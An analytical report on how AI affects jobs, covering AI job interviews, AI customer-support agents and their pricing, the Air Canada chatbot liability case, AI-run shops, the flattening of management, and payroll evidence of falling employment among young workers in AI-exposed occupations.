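Hiring did not get faster. Among remote applicants who went on to start work, the median wait for an interview fell from 0.51 days to 0.32, but the median wait between interview and offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7. The recruiters had not met these applicants, and reviewing them became the bottleneck.

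Jabarian and Henkel estimate how many interviews a firm needs before it recovers a one-off cost of $10,000:

| Cost of a human interview | AI at $1.30 | AI at $2.06 | AI at $3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.48 (low wages, as in the Philippines) | 8,475 | 23,810 | Never |
| $3.50 (middle wages) | 4,545 | 6,944 | 21,277 |
| $6.37 (high wages) | 1,972 | 2,320 | 2,994 |

At 5,000 interviews a month, the volume used elsewhere in the paper, the cheapest AI would pay for itself in under two months even at Philippine wages. These are adjusted estimates rather than the firm's accounts, and they leave out any extra time recruiters spend reviewing. The saving in the first cell is only $1.18 per interview, so extra review costing half as much as a human interview would eliminate it.

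### AI agents that answer customers themselves

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August 2024 trial in which Taobao had an AI agent replace support workers in some customer chats. Of the 647 workers in the trial, 302 were chosen at random to supervise the agent. It handled only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. A worker took over when monitoring software flagged a chat, or earlier if the worker expected a problem.

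The table compares the AI's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. The paper treats differences in log duration as percentage changes, which overstates large falls and understates large rises. The duration figures in the table are converted to actual percentage changes.

| How the AI's chat ended | Share | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
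| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Handover: problem beyond the AI | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Handover: software detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Handover: worker stepped in early | 12.3% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

The AI finished 35% of its chats without help, or about 2% of everything customers asked. After those chats, customers were no more likely to return than after talking to a person, but they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues think the ratings were lower because of how the AI communicated, since it seems to have solved the problem about as often as people did.

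Handing chats over to workers worked well for technical problems but badly when the customer was already annoyed. In chats flagged for frustration, workers replied more slowly, wrote less and proposed fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought they had already lost the customer. Workers who used their own judgement to decide when to step in did so earlier, and the damage was smaller.

The experiment randomly assigned workers to supervise the AI, but it did not randomize which chats the AI failed on. Those chats were probably harder than the records show, so some of the extra time after a handover comes from the difficulty of the chat rather than from the AI. For the same reason, the AI looks faster than it is in the chats it finished. Comparing all standard chats avoids this bias. In that comparison, duration fell by about 15% and ratings fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3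 points, which is not distinguishable from zero in the main analysis, though a check using hourly data showed a significant increase.

Today's systems are far more capable than Taobao's was in 2024. The company behind Fin, a widely used AI support agent, publishes an average resolution rate of 76%, according to its competitor Fini. That rate has no human comparison group and depends on the company's own definition of a resolution.

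AI did worse in another replacement test, this time in debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to make late payments. The AI callers were substantially less effective. Unlike a job applicant, who wants the interview to go well, a debtor may be glad of a caller who is easy to put off. Switching to human callers after six days closed much, but not all, of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. A lender that counted only the cost of each call would miss this loss.

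### What one contact costs

Suppliers of AI support agents increasingly charge by result, which makes the price easy to set against a wage. These are published prices for four products:

| Product | Price | What the customer's firm pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Gorgias | $0.60 to $1.27 | Each resolution |
| Fin | $0.99 | Each resolution, and some handovers |
| Zendesk | $1.50 | Each automated resolution |
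| Salesforce Agentforce | $2, plus a subscription | Each conversation, resolved or not |

The Fin price comes from Fin's help pages, and the software vendor Macha found it unchanged on 24 September 2026, two weeks after Salesforce completed its purchase of the company. The Zendesk price comes from a listing on the AWS marketplace. Zendesk is now moving customers to tiered pricing and gives the prices only on request. The figures for Gorgias and Agentforce come from two of Fin's comparison pages, *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* and *AI Customer Service Pricing Models Compared*.

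A firm that pays per conversation also pays for the ones the AI fails to resolve. If the AI resolves 60% of conversations, a price of $2 per conversation comes to $3.33 per resolution.

Good figures for the cost of human contacts are scarcer. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts a case handled by a person at about $10 to $15 in *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing*, but does not name the country. Offshore agents cost far less. The research company Gartner (2026) forecast in January that AI would cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which it said was more than many offshore agents who serve consumers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI suppliers to stop subsidising their prices, and harder questions to need more computing.

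The invented support company from the economic models spent $1 per AI contact on oversight and lost 50 cents to errors. At Fin's price, its AI would cost $2.49 per contact in total. With 600,000 AI contacts a year and one-off costs of $2.1 million, the payback period depends almost entirely on whom the AI replaces:

- If a human contact costs $12.50, the firm saves about $10 each time and recovers its costs in about four months.
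- If an offshore contact costs $3, the firm saves 51 cents and needs almost seven years.

A company that moved its support abroad years ago has already made much of the saving that AI suppliers advertise. At Gartner's forecast price, replacing its agents with AI would cost more than it saved.

### What counts as resolved

Fin counts a resolution when the customer says the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. It assumes the problem is solved after 24 hours of silence. According to Fin's help page, it charges for a customer who gives up in frustration and leaves. It doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

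Fin also charges for some contacts that it hands over to a person. For example, a firm may set up a procedure in which the AI collects the details of a damaged order and passes the case to an agent. Fin bills that handover as an "outcome", so the firm pays for both the AI and the agent. Intercom, as the company was then called, presented this as a way to capture more of the value its customers get.

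Zendesk uses a stricter test. It waits 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the AI met the request. Conversations that pass count as "verified", and the rest count only as "contained", meaning the customer left. This catches some false resolutions, though it relies on one AI to check another.

Neither waiting period is long compared with the seven days measured at Taobao, where 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue. People handled nearly all of those chats, so high return rates are not unique to AI. An employer needs to know how much the return rate differs between AI and human staff, measured over the same period and across phone, email and chat. Suppose 760 of 1,000 contacts count as resolved under Fin's own rules, for a fee of $752. If 10% of those customers later phone when a human answer would have satisfied them, the 76 extra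 calls cost $950 at $12.50 each, more than the AI fee.

### The contacts left for people

AI agents resolve the easy contacts first, so their share of contacts is larger than their share of the work. The invented company let 60 of its 100 human agents go because the AI resolved 60% of contacts, which assumes that every contact takes the same time. If the contacts the AI resolved had taken human agents half as long as the others, the AI would remove only 43% of the work, and the company could cut 43 jobs. The average cost of a contact handled by a human would rise from $6.00 to $8.55, and the payback period would lengthen from 1 year to 1.9 years.

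If the company cuts 60 jobs anyway, the remaining 40 agents have the work of 57. Customers wait longer, and some of the agents will probably leave. The resolution rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many people a firm can do without. A better measure is the number of hours its agents used to spend on the contacts that AI now resolves.

Chats at Taobao lasted longer after handover, which suggests that failed AI chats add to workers' load. But workers who supervised the AI did slightly better on the chats it took no part in. Those chats became about 2% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched between customers less often. The average rating across all chats did not clearly change.

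This benefit may depend on workers keeping a mix of tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a separate team of AI supervisors could catch frustrated customers sooner, but its members would deal with upset people all day and might lose touch with ordinary cases. A firm would probably have to pay them more to stay. Gartner also predicts that by 2028, new regulation will increase the volume of contacts handled by human staff by 30%.

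### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

A Canadian case partly settled who pays for an AI's mistakes. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

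In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had given a customer false information and the airline had not taken reasonable care to prevent this. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

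The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may have used scripted answers rather than a language model. The tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to an AI agent that makes up a refund policy, though courts elsewhere might not follow it.

A human agent who gave the same wrong answer could also have made Air Canada liable, but until someone corrects it, a faulty AI system can mislead every customer who asks the same question, not just those one agent serves. If one AI contact in a thousand led to a $600 payment, roughly what Air Canada paid in US dollars, the average cost would be 60 cents per contact, more than half of Fin's fee. Most misled customers never sue, so the actual cost to firms is probably much lower.

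## Managers: trials and studies of removing layers

The Air Canada ruling held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong reply. Taking responsibility for results is one part of a manager's job. The other parts are allocating work, reporting to superiors, monitoring and coaching staff, and making decisions. AI could take over some of these tasks, so that each remaining manager supervises more people. It could also help staff with their own work so that they need less managing.

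The evidence on managers is much thinner than for developers or support staff. It consists mainly of one large study of programmers, a few trials of shops run by AI systems, and older research on bosses and company structure.

### Developers who coordinate less

In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues studied whether people who use AI spend less time coordinating with others. GitHub gave free Copilot access to developers of popular open-source projects, using a secret ranking to decide who qualified. The researchers compared developers just inside and just outside the cut-off, who should otherwise be alike, over two years from June 2022.

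Project management here meant activities such as handling and assigning bug reports, reviewing others' code and planning on shared boards. Its share of developers' recorded activity fell by 10 percentage points, from about 40%, while coding's share rose by 5.4 points. Developers with free access asked for fewer code reviews and worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators than the usual 22.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Only about 16% of developers just inside the cut-off ever used Copilot. For them to account for the whole drop, project management's share of their activity would have had to fall by about 60 percentage points, which is more than the 40% it started from. The study misses people who had Copilot through their employer, which may explain part of the mismatch. The effect also weakened after the first year, to about 8% for project management.

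Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that AI could flatten company hierarchies, but they studied public open-source projects, not companies removing managers. They also studied Copilot when it was mostly an autocomplete tool. In DX's more recent data, pull requests are larger and reviews are slower, so a team lead who answers fewer questions may spend the saved time reviewing more code.

### AI systems that run shops

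In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it lost money. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models, added software for tracking customers and costs, and made the AI check prices and delivery times before quoting them. After that, the shop rarely had a losing week.

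Anthropic also gave the AI shopkeeper an AI boss, called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for leniency towards customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved these requests about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thought the shop may have made money despite its boss, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. In this shop, the checklist of required checks did part of a manager's monitoring better than the second AI did.

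Andon Labs included human staff in its later trials. In 2026 it gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Within two weeks of opening, it had made mistakes in employees' schedules and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September, $60,000 of the money was left (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

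In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports how Luna, the AI manager, handled an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. For months, Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

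A clerk at the shop called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but he also said, "It's almost like I'm running the store." If a clerk does the managing on a clerk's wage, the shop may save a manager's salary, but it does so by giving the manager's work to the clerk rather than to the AI.

Mona, an AI agent that runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, obtained permits and opened accounts with suppliers, but then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes failed to order bread. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up (Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, running the AI cost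 as much as the café's entire revenue or more.

These losses are weak evidence about AI as a middle manager. Andon Labs did not run a comparable shop with a human in charge, and many new shops lose money. Luna and Mona also had to decide what to sell, which middle managers rarely do. In August, Luna still ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than the ones that score highest in the tests on freelance projects. The attendance case is only one example, but it is more relevant because applying a written rule to a shift record is routine supervision.

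### Which of a manager's tasks AI can do

Office reporting looks like the easiest task to hand over to AI. In the survey *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development* (2025), managers and executives were more likely than engineers to use AI for project management and internal technical drafting. The survey does not show whether their firms needed fewer managers as a result.

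| Task | Evidence that AI can do it | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating work | Luna scheduled staff; Seymour Cash set targets | Luna made scheduling mistakes |
| Reporting | Managers already use AI for drafting | No measure of managers' time saved |
| Monitoring | Luna issued warnings for lateness | Luna lost track of its own attendance policy |
| Coaching | Support agents kept some of their gains when their AI assistant was down | Covers replies to customers, not careers or conflicts |
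| Deciding | Luna hired staff and set prices | Needless orders; overly lenient approvals |
| Answering for results | None | Andon Labs is the legal employer; Air Canada had to pay |

Britta Matthes, of the German employment research institute IAB, expects that as AI takes over reports and data, managers will concentrate on strategy, developing their teams and recruiting. Recruiting may not be secure, however, because in the Philippine trial AI interviews led to more job offers than interviews by recruiters, although people still made the hiring decisions.

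### What a good boss adds

The loss from removing a manager depends on how much that manager raises the output of others. In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015) measured this effect at a large company whose computers recorded service workers' output. The data covered 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses over five years.

According to the summary in NBER's *The Value of Bosses*, each worker produced about 1.3 more units an hour under a boss in the top tenth than under one in the bottom tenth. A typical boss had nine workers, so the team produced about 11.7 more units an hour under the better boss. That is slightly more than one extra worker would add, since the average worker produced about 10.3 units an hour. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave.

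Lazear and colleagues estimate that an average boss is roughly 1.75 times as productive as an average worker. This figure is less certain than their estimate of the gap between good and bad bosses, because the study compares bosses with one another and has to assume how much a team would produce without one.

Lazear, Shaw and Stanton concluded in a 2012 draft that a boss's main activity is teaching skills that last. A firm that removes managers may therefore notice little at first, because its staff keep what they have learned. The loss would then grow as trained people leave and new ones get less coaching. The study covered work that was easy to measure, and managers of lawyers or designers may add more value or less.

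### Larger teams and flatter firms

When a firm removes a layer of management, the remaining managers have to supervise more people. Suppose a company has 4,096 front-line workers and every manager supervises the same number of people. With L levels of management, each manager supervises 4,096^(1/L) people.

| Invented company | Four levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| People per manager | 8 | 16 |
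| Number of managers | 585 | 273 |

Removing one level of management cuts 312 managers, or 53%, if the company reorganizes every team to be twice as large. If it only dismissed the 64 managers one level above the first-line managers, each of the eight people above them would have 64 direct reports.

Suppose a manager spends 90 minutes a week on each person, or 12 hours for a team of eight. If AI takes over 30 of those minutes by doing schedules and reports, the same 12 hours are enough for a team of 12. A manager with 16 people would need four more hours a week or have to cut back on coaching.

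If each manager costs $150,000 a year, the company saves $46.8 million before AI fees and severance pay. Its front-line workers, at $60,000 each, cost about $246 million. If their output is worth only what the company pays them, a 19% fall in output would cancel the saving. The gap between the best and worst bosses in Lazear and colleagues' study was about 13% of average output, so the cut could well save money. But a manager stretched across 16 people might do less for each of them than the worst bosses in the study did for each of nine. Output is also usually worth more to a firm than the wages it pays for it, so a smaller fall could cancel the saving.

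Large firms began removing management layers long before they had language models. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Rajan and Wulf examined job descriptions, reporting lines and pay at more than 300 large US companies. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from four in 1986 to seven by the end of the 1990s, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell.

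A company can flatten its hierarchy without cutting managers or giving people lower down more freedom. In *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, Guadalupe, Li and Wulf found that most of the additional people reporting to the chief executive were functional managers, such as heads of finance or personnel. Later research by Wulf, quoted in Organizations and Markets' *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy* (2013), found that flattened firms had more control at the top and that their chief executives were more involved in internal operations. These studies cover the top of the hierarchy, whereas the current argument about AI is mostly about middle managers.

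### Gartner's forecast

In October 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that through 2026, a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, eliminating more than half of their middle-management positions. It expected AI to take over scheduling, reporting and performance monitoring, according to Businessworld, and warned that junior staff could lose mentors.

Surveys suggest that flattening is common. About 41% of employees surveyed by the consultancy Korn Ferry said their company had cut management layers in the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*). In a Korn Ferry survey of more than 16,000 workers in 11 countries, 42% reported cuts in management posts over two years, according to a Ukrainian report, *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026). The report lists cost-cutting and faster decisions as reasons alongside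 AI. In the same survey, 55% of managers reported exhaustion, and 39% of workers said a lack of managers left them disoriented.

Neither figure confirms the forecast. A company that removed only three of its 100 managers would count as having made cuts, but Gartner predicted that AI would cause the loss of more than half.

Evidence from job adverts is also inconclusive. Firstup's *Vanishing Middle Management & the Communication Gaps They Leave Behind*, a software vendor's guide, reports that US employers advertised 42% fewer middle-management jobs at the end of 2024 than at the start of 2022. It does not name its source, and nearly all of the fall came before Gartner made its forecast. Early 2022 was also near the end of a hiring boom in technology, so any later figure looks low by comparison.

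If the flattened organisations were of average size, the forecast implies that AI would eliminate more than a tenth of all middle-management jobs. Layoff counts allow a rough check. From January 2025 to November 2026, US employers attributed 197,229 announced job cuts to AI, across all occupations. Even if all of these were middle-management jobs, they would make up a tenth of the total only if the US had fewer than two million middle managers, or about one for every 80 employees.

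That makes the forecast look far too high for the United States but does not disprove it. The count leaves out posts that firms quietly stopped filling, and Gartner's forecast covers organisations of all sizes, including small ones with few managers to lose. Settling the question would require headcounts by management level up to the end of 2026 and the reason for each reduction.

### Amazon's layers

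Amazon shows how hard it is to separate AI from other causes. In September 2024, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that each major division should raise its ratio of individual contributors, who manage nobody, to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. An average of eight people per manager would then become 9.2. If the number of other staff stayed the same, Amazon would need 13% fewer managers, far less than the cut of half that Gartner predicted. A division could also reach the target without dismissing anyone, by making some managers individual contributors.

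In his memo, Jassy complained about too many meetings and reviews before a decision and did not give AI as a reason. He also denied that AI was behind the 14,000 corporate job cuts of October 2025, a total that does not show how many managers were cut. But in June 2025 he had told staff that he expected AI to shrink Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. An employer who expects this may be more willing to remove a layer of managers, even if no AI system yet does their work.

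Amazon's plan for fewer managers began as an effort to reduce bureaucracy, and AI may have made it easier to continue. Block, by contrast, has publicly tied its cuts to AI. Better evidence of AI's role at either company would be a record of which management tasks the software took over and whether managers spent less time on each person as their teams grew.

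## Payroll data: fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Economists can use payroll records to count workers by age and occupation. These records capture reduced hiring as well as announced cuts such as those at Amazon and Block. In the United States, they show no broad job loss since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But employment among workers in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen in the others.

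The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford economists first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US employees in total. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. If the set of firms could change, employment would appear to grow whenever ADP won a new client. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's version of the 2023 task ratings.

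### How the 19% gap arises

The table sets employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in November 2022 to 100.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, it would also stand at 110. It stands at 89, which is 19% lower (89 / 110 = 0.81).

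Because this figure is a comparison, it includes growth that didn't happen as well as jobs that were lost. Of the 21 missing jobs per 100, 11 disappeared and 10 were never added. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a junior analyst widens the gap by lowering employment in exposed occupations and raising it in others, yet still has a job. Employment for the whole age group fell by only 2%, while employment at all ages in the sample grew by 6%. The exposed occupations employed 57% of these young workers in 2022, so their 11% decline took about 6 points off the group's employment, and growth in other occupations restored about 4.

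Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total.

Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but these came from a different method that adjusted for events at each firm. By the simpler method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened by four percentage points since. Fortune (2026), citing the Stanford team's online dashboard, reports that young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by about 4% a year after that.

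The decline extends beyond technology. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. This also suggests that the main cause was not the 2022 change in US tax law that stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 21% in the West and 7% in the South.

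### Fewer hires, similar pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes more from reduced hiring than from separations (dismissals and resignations). Separation rates have fallen since 2022, and for young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure, while hiring rates in the two groups diverged.

A modest cut in hiring can shrink this age group quickly because its members soon grow out of it. Suppose a firm has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and each year 45% of them either turn 26 or leave. The firm has to hire 45 people a year to keep the number steady. If it hires 39 instead, the group shrinks to 94 after one year, 91 after two and 89 after three, an 11% drop without any dismissals.

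*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public Census data to show that the split between hiring and separations also depends on definitions. Hiring accounts for about 62% of young workers' relative net loss in exposed industries if the count includes only new hires still employed at the end of the quarter, but about 19% if it also includes people who start and leave within the same quarter. The fall in employment is the same under both definitions. It is therefore safer to say that fewer young people hold these jobs than to say that firms have dismissed none of them.

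Another analysis, summarised in the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, supports the hiring explanation. Employment fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, a group that would include many new graduates. Layoffs played a smaller part.

As far as the records show, firms are saving by employing fewer young workers rather than by lowering their pay. Among new hires in their early twenties, starting base pay shows no clear relationship with exposure. Employers may be slow to lower pay, or the effects of AI on different tasks may cancel out. The data could also miss some of the adjustment, because ADP's base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

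### Automation and two kinds of knowledge

To see whether the type of AI use matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. The table shows the change in employment associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each type of use, which is roughly the difference between a typical occupation and one clearly above average. The estimates adjust for how much people use Claude for the occupation overall.

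| Age | More automation use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | No clear change |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | No clear change |
| 41–49 | No clear change | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | No clear change | +1.5% (weak evidence) |

Employment falls for young workers in jobs where AI does the task, and rises slightly for workers over 40 in jobs where AI helps a person do it. With newer usage records, the figure for the youngest group is −8.4%. Meng and Chen looked for the same difference between the two types of use in a national survey. Their result points in the same direction but is too imprecise to confirm it.

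Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the age difference arises because younger and older workers have different kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is written in textbooks and procedures and taught in courses. Tacit knowledge comes from mentoring and repeated practice in real situations. A new accountant knows the rules for valuing stock, for example, while an experienced one also knows which clients tend to count it wrongly. Language models learn from text, so they may replace codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, and recent graduates have mostly codified knowledge.

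The researchers scored each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score uses required education and subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score uses required experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. After allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for experienced workers holds but the result for young workers does not. The slower growth for young workers could therefore come from AI replacing codified knowledge or from some other problem in graduate jobs, and the data can't show which.

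### The Census study

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link employers to employees. These records avoid the bias of relying on one payroll company's clients, but they classify workers by industry and state, not occupation. A bank's programmers and security guards therefore get the same exposure score.

In the most exposed fifth of these industry and state combinations, employment of 22 to 24-year-olds fell by 12.4% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from a drop in hiring that began immediately after the release. The pattern appears in most sectors.

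The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it can rise even if firms hire no more graduates than before. The rate compares new hires with existing staff, and there were fewer existing staff. In the invented firm above, hiring 39 people gives a rate of 39% with the original 100 workers but 43% with the 91 who remain two years later.

### Junior staff at firms that adopt AI

An exposed occupation may include many firms that hardly use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) instead compares firms that have adopted generative AI with firms that haven't. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the sample had done so. The paper takes staff numbers from LinkedIn profiles and splits them into junior and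 senior positions.

Junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. Six quarters after ChatGPT's release, it was about 9% lower at adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. The fall is similar when measured from each firm's first AI advert, at 8% after eight quarters. Among adopters' junior staff, the decline was concentrated in highly exposed occupations.

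Adopters hired an estimated 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than they otherwise would have. This was probably a reduction of around 25%, rather than the roughly 80% that Hosseini and Lichtinger report. They divide by an average of 5.1 junior hires that appears to cover all firms, but adopters are about five times as large as other firms and, judging by the paper's averages, hired roughly 15 juniors per quarter. Separations also fell by 1.1 per quarter, which offset some of the lost hiring.

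The study also helps explain why juniors can lose jobs to a tool that helps them most. In experiments, juniors and seniors usually do the same task, but in a firm juniors do more of the routine tasks that AI can take over. AI also makes them faster at the rest, so a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer of them. Demand for juniors could recover if AI let them take on work that used to require senior staff.

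Hosseini and Lichtinger checked this against 355,013 job adverts from 1,000 firms. AI-exposed tasks became less common in junior adverts at firms that adopted AI, relative to junior adverts at other firms, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They found no similar change in senior adverts and no sign of senior tasks moving into junior jobs.

The early start of the decline is harder to explain, because few firms could have automated much by the first quarter of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers expected AI to take over junior work soon and slowed hiring to avoid layoffs later. If those managers expected too much, the decline may be temporary. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that casts some doubt on Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation. Employers who saw evidence of AI's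 capabilities raised their estimates of how much work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

Firms also chose whether to adopt AI, and the adopters were larger and more often in technology. Adopters and non-adopters followed similar paths before 2023, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Raymond and Dillon deal with it better by using the dates of firms' contract reviews with GitHub. They also found less hiring of junior software engineers, but the other study of firms that adopted Copilot found more hiring. Meng and Chen note that in Denmark, researchers found no early-career decline specific to workplaces that adopted AI.

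### Changes within the jobs on offer

Counting workers by occupation misses changes in what employers ask them to do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, studied these changes using 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advert and judge how many AI could speed up substantially, so two adverts for the same occupation can have different exposure scores.

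Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline from the third quarter of 2023 onwards to hiring reallocation, in which firms advertise fewer of the more exposed jobs. For example, a publisher might advertise for fewer copywriters. They attribute another 39.5% to job redesign, as when the publisher still wants a copywriter but asks for customer interviews instead of first drafts. The rest comes from the two happening together.

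Reallocation accounts for 71% of the change in senior jobs. The mix is more even for junior jobs, so a graduate may find both fewer openings and different duties in those that remain. But adverts show what employers want, not whom they hire or what the new employees do. The decomposition also doesn't establish that AI caused the changes.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they do not estimate AI's causal effect. The most direct challenge to an AI explanation is that exposed jobs were already doing poorly before ChatGPT.

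Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupation were to claim benefits. In exposed occupations, that risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. LinkedIn profiles show that graduates from the classes of 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and these gaps also opened before the release.

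Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the trends diverged earlier, but they separate the end of the pandemic boom from what followed. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. If the end of the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level.

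Unemployment claims are also a weak test for this age group, because someone who has never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this, and their graduate data are more relevant. Together, the two studies suggest that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but they don't show how much AI has added to it since.

Higher interest rates are an obvious possible explanation because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, are among those who point to such wider economic forces, in *Looking for the Ladder*. In Frank and colleagues' data, the narrowing of the gap in unemployment risk tracks the interest rate. Once they account for interest rates, ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more.

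In the payroll data, however, interest rates explain very little. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity narrows the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall.

The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss effects on office jobs. Tucker estimates that interest rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative employment decline. That seems more reasonable than attributing none or all of the decline to interest rates.

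### Education and remote work

The payroll result weakens most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. The 17.9-point gap shrinks to 9.1 points, with only weak evidence that it differs from zero. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap shrinks from 19.3 to 5.9 points and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

The smaller figure, which adjusts for education, is better if graduates' employment fell because the pandemic disrupted their studies. If AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, the larger figure is better, because adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range.

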